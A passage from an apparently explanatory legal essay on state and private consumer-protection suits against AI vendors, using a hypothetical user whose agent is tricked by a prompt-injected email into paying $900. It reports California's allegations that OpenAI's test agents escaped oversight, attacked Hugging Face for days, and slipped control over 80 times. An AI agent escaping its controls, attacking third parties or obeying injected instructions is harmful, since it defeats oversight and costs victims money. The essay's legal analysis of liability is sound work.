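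The laws of Arkansas and Kansas forbid "unconscionable" practices rather than unfair ones. Courts usually reserve "unconscionable" for extreme one-sidedness or exploitation. In its suit against OpenAI, Arkansas also brought claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state wants $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and repayment and damages for users. It also wants the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. The FTC could not get most of that money for a first violation of Section 5.

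Florida had sued in June, and it seems to have written its complaint to meet either test of unfairness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists two counts of "unfair and immoral acts", a phrase that recalls the cigarette rule. According to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state also argues that the dangers met all three federal conditions. In September, Florida asked the court to stop ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

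No court appears to have decided by early December whether any of the practices in these suits was unfair, and the cases may end without such a ruling. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press. A similar settlement with OpenAI would pay the states and change ChatGPT, but it would not establish what the law requires of other vendors.

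If a judge accepted Arizona's theory that selling an inadequately tested AI product is unfair, a user could argue the same about an agent that its deployer had never tested on emails containing prompt injections. An Iowa decision would be the most useful to the FTC because the state's test is so close to the federal one, though it would not bind a federal court. None of these rulings would settle whether a vendor is liable for a thief's actions, because the chatbot harms involve only ChatGPT and its users.

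The states' broadest claims would help less. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. If a judge dismissed that harm as speculative, the ruling would have little bearing on a user's loss of $900.

The FTC has argued that federal law overrides some state laws on AI, but the October suits rely mostly on consumer protection statutes that apply to every business.

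### California's suit over agents

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is closer to a security case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which let hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

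The allegations about monitoring are the most likely to apply to prompt injection. They resemble the FTC's charge that Nomad had no adequate means of detecting unusual transactions. If a court held that failing to monitor one's agents is unfair under the Unfair Competition Law, the same reasoning could apply to a deployer that did not monitor its agents' payments. But the state also relies on public nuisance, which concerns dangers to the community at large, and a ruling on that ground alone would not decide whether the conduct was unfair.

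California's attorney general can seek more than a private plaintiff can, including up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. Since 2024, the office has also been able to make a company give up its profits from a violation, and those profits go into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. According to Boone, the attorney general wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in this case. In a case like the mailbox example, the fund might pay a user who would get nothing under the ordinary restitution rule.

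States have also used these laws in ordinary security cases, which may be better models for an injection suit than the cases against OpenAI. Nebraska sued the camera maker Lorex in September 2025, alleging that it put residents' security at risk. Two months later, a court let the state proceed with its suit against Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, over a breach that affected nearly 900,000 Nebraskans.

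### A private suit over $900

No user appears to have sued an AI vendor over a prompt injection in 2025 or 2026. The private suits against OpenAI concern other harms, but they show how a lawyer might plead a prompt injection case. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, combines a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law with claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The user in the mailbox example could try the same combination, since a negligence or product claim may bring damages that the Unfair Competition Law does not. But these claims often exclude purely financial losses, a rule that helped BJ's defeat a suit by credit unions in Massachusetts over the cost of replacing stolen cards.

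She could also try to use Section 5 indirectly. Some courts let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that the defendant violated a statute meant to protect them. In 2019, a federal judge in Georgia allowed victims of the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax to rely on Section 5 this way. Other judges have refused, because Congress did not let consumers enforce Section 5.

Her loss is easy to prove if the bank has not refunded her. If it has, *Dieffenbach v. Barnes & Noble* (2018) would help. Thieves had tampered with card readers in the company's bookshops, and one customer's bank took three days to restore her money. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that losing the use of the money for those days was enough for her California claim to proceed. A user whose agent was only fooled in a researcher's demonstration would have no such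 loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot get damages in federal court for a risk of harm that never materialized.

Next she would have to show that the vendor's practice caused the theft. The vendor's records would show whether the agent had read the stranger's email just before it paid, but she could usually demand them only after a judge let her case proceed. She would also need evidence that a confirmation step would have prevented the loss, which would be hard to get if she habitually approved payments without looking.

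An AI vendor could quote the court's warning in *Dieffenbach* that customers might struggle to collect from Barnes & Noble because it was itself a victim of the thieves. The plaintiff could answer that the bookseller's card readers only leaked information, while the vendor's agent itself sent the money. She could also cite the *Qchex* decision on responsibility for a system that carries out fraud. That decision interprets the FTC Act, so a state judge could follow it but would not have to.

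The vendor might then invoke Section 230, which protects websites that carry other people's words and also applies to state claims. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The parents who sued objected to Snap's own design, not to anything its users had posted, and the user in the mailbox example could likewise object to her agent's design. Section 230 would be a stronger defence if the agent had only shown her a scammer's message and she had paid the scammer herself.

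### Arbitration and the terms of service

Her biggest obstacle may be the contract she accepted. If it sends disputes to private arbitration and forbids class actions, she will probably have to pursue her $900 alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple wanted to bring a class action over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. California's courts had often refused to enforce class action bans in consumer contracts when the sums in dispute were small, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that policy.

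Few lawyers would take an individual $900 case, even in Massachusetts or Illinois, where the vendor might have to pay their fees. If 1,000 users each lost $900 to the same email, a class action could claim $900,000, but only a handful of them might bring separate claims. Many arbitration clauses let customers use a small claims court, which would suit a user with a $900 loss better, but she would have to explain prompt injection to the judge without a lawyer or an expert witness. Even without an arbitration clause, Iowa's statute requires the attorney general to approve a class action first.

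The contract may also cap the vendor's liability at a small sum or make the user responsible for everything her agent does. Courts are less willing to enforce such terms against claims under consumer protection statutes than against ordinary contract claims. Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for instance, consumers cannot waive the statute's protections. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court also held that an arbitration clause cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an injunction protecting the public. A Californian might therefore obtain a court order requiring a confirmation step for every user but recover none of her own money.

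People who never accepted the terms are freer to sue in court. If the agent forwarded a client's tax return from the user's mailbox, the user's arbitration agreement would ordinarily not bind the client, and she could join other victims in a class action. But she might have trouble proving a loss unless someone had misused the document.

The contract does not bind a state attorney general either. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from seeking compensation for him, because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. The same logic applies to states. An attorney general could therefore seek repayment for all 1,000 users in one suit where state law allows it. The users would have no control over the suit, and the attorney general could settle it for a penalty paid to the state.
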